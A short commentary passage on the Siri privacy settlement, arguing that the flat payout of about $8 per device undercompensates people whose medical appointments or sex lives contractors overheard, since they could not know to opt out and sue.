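The payments look much worse for people whose medical appointments or sex lives contractors overheard. Those who claimed would get about $8 per device from the Siri settlement, the same as someone whose HomePod had once activated during an unimportant private chat. They would probably never learn that a stranger had listened, so they couldn't have known to opt out and sue for more.
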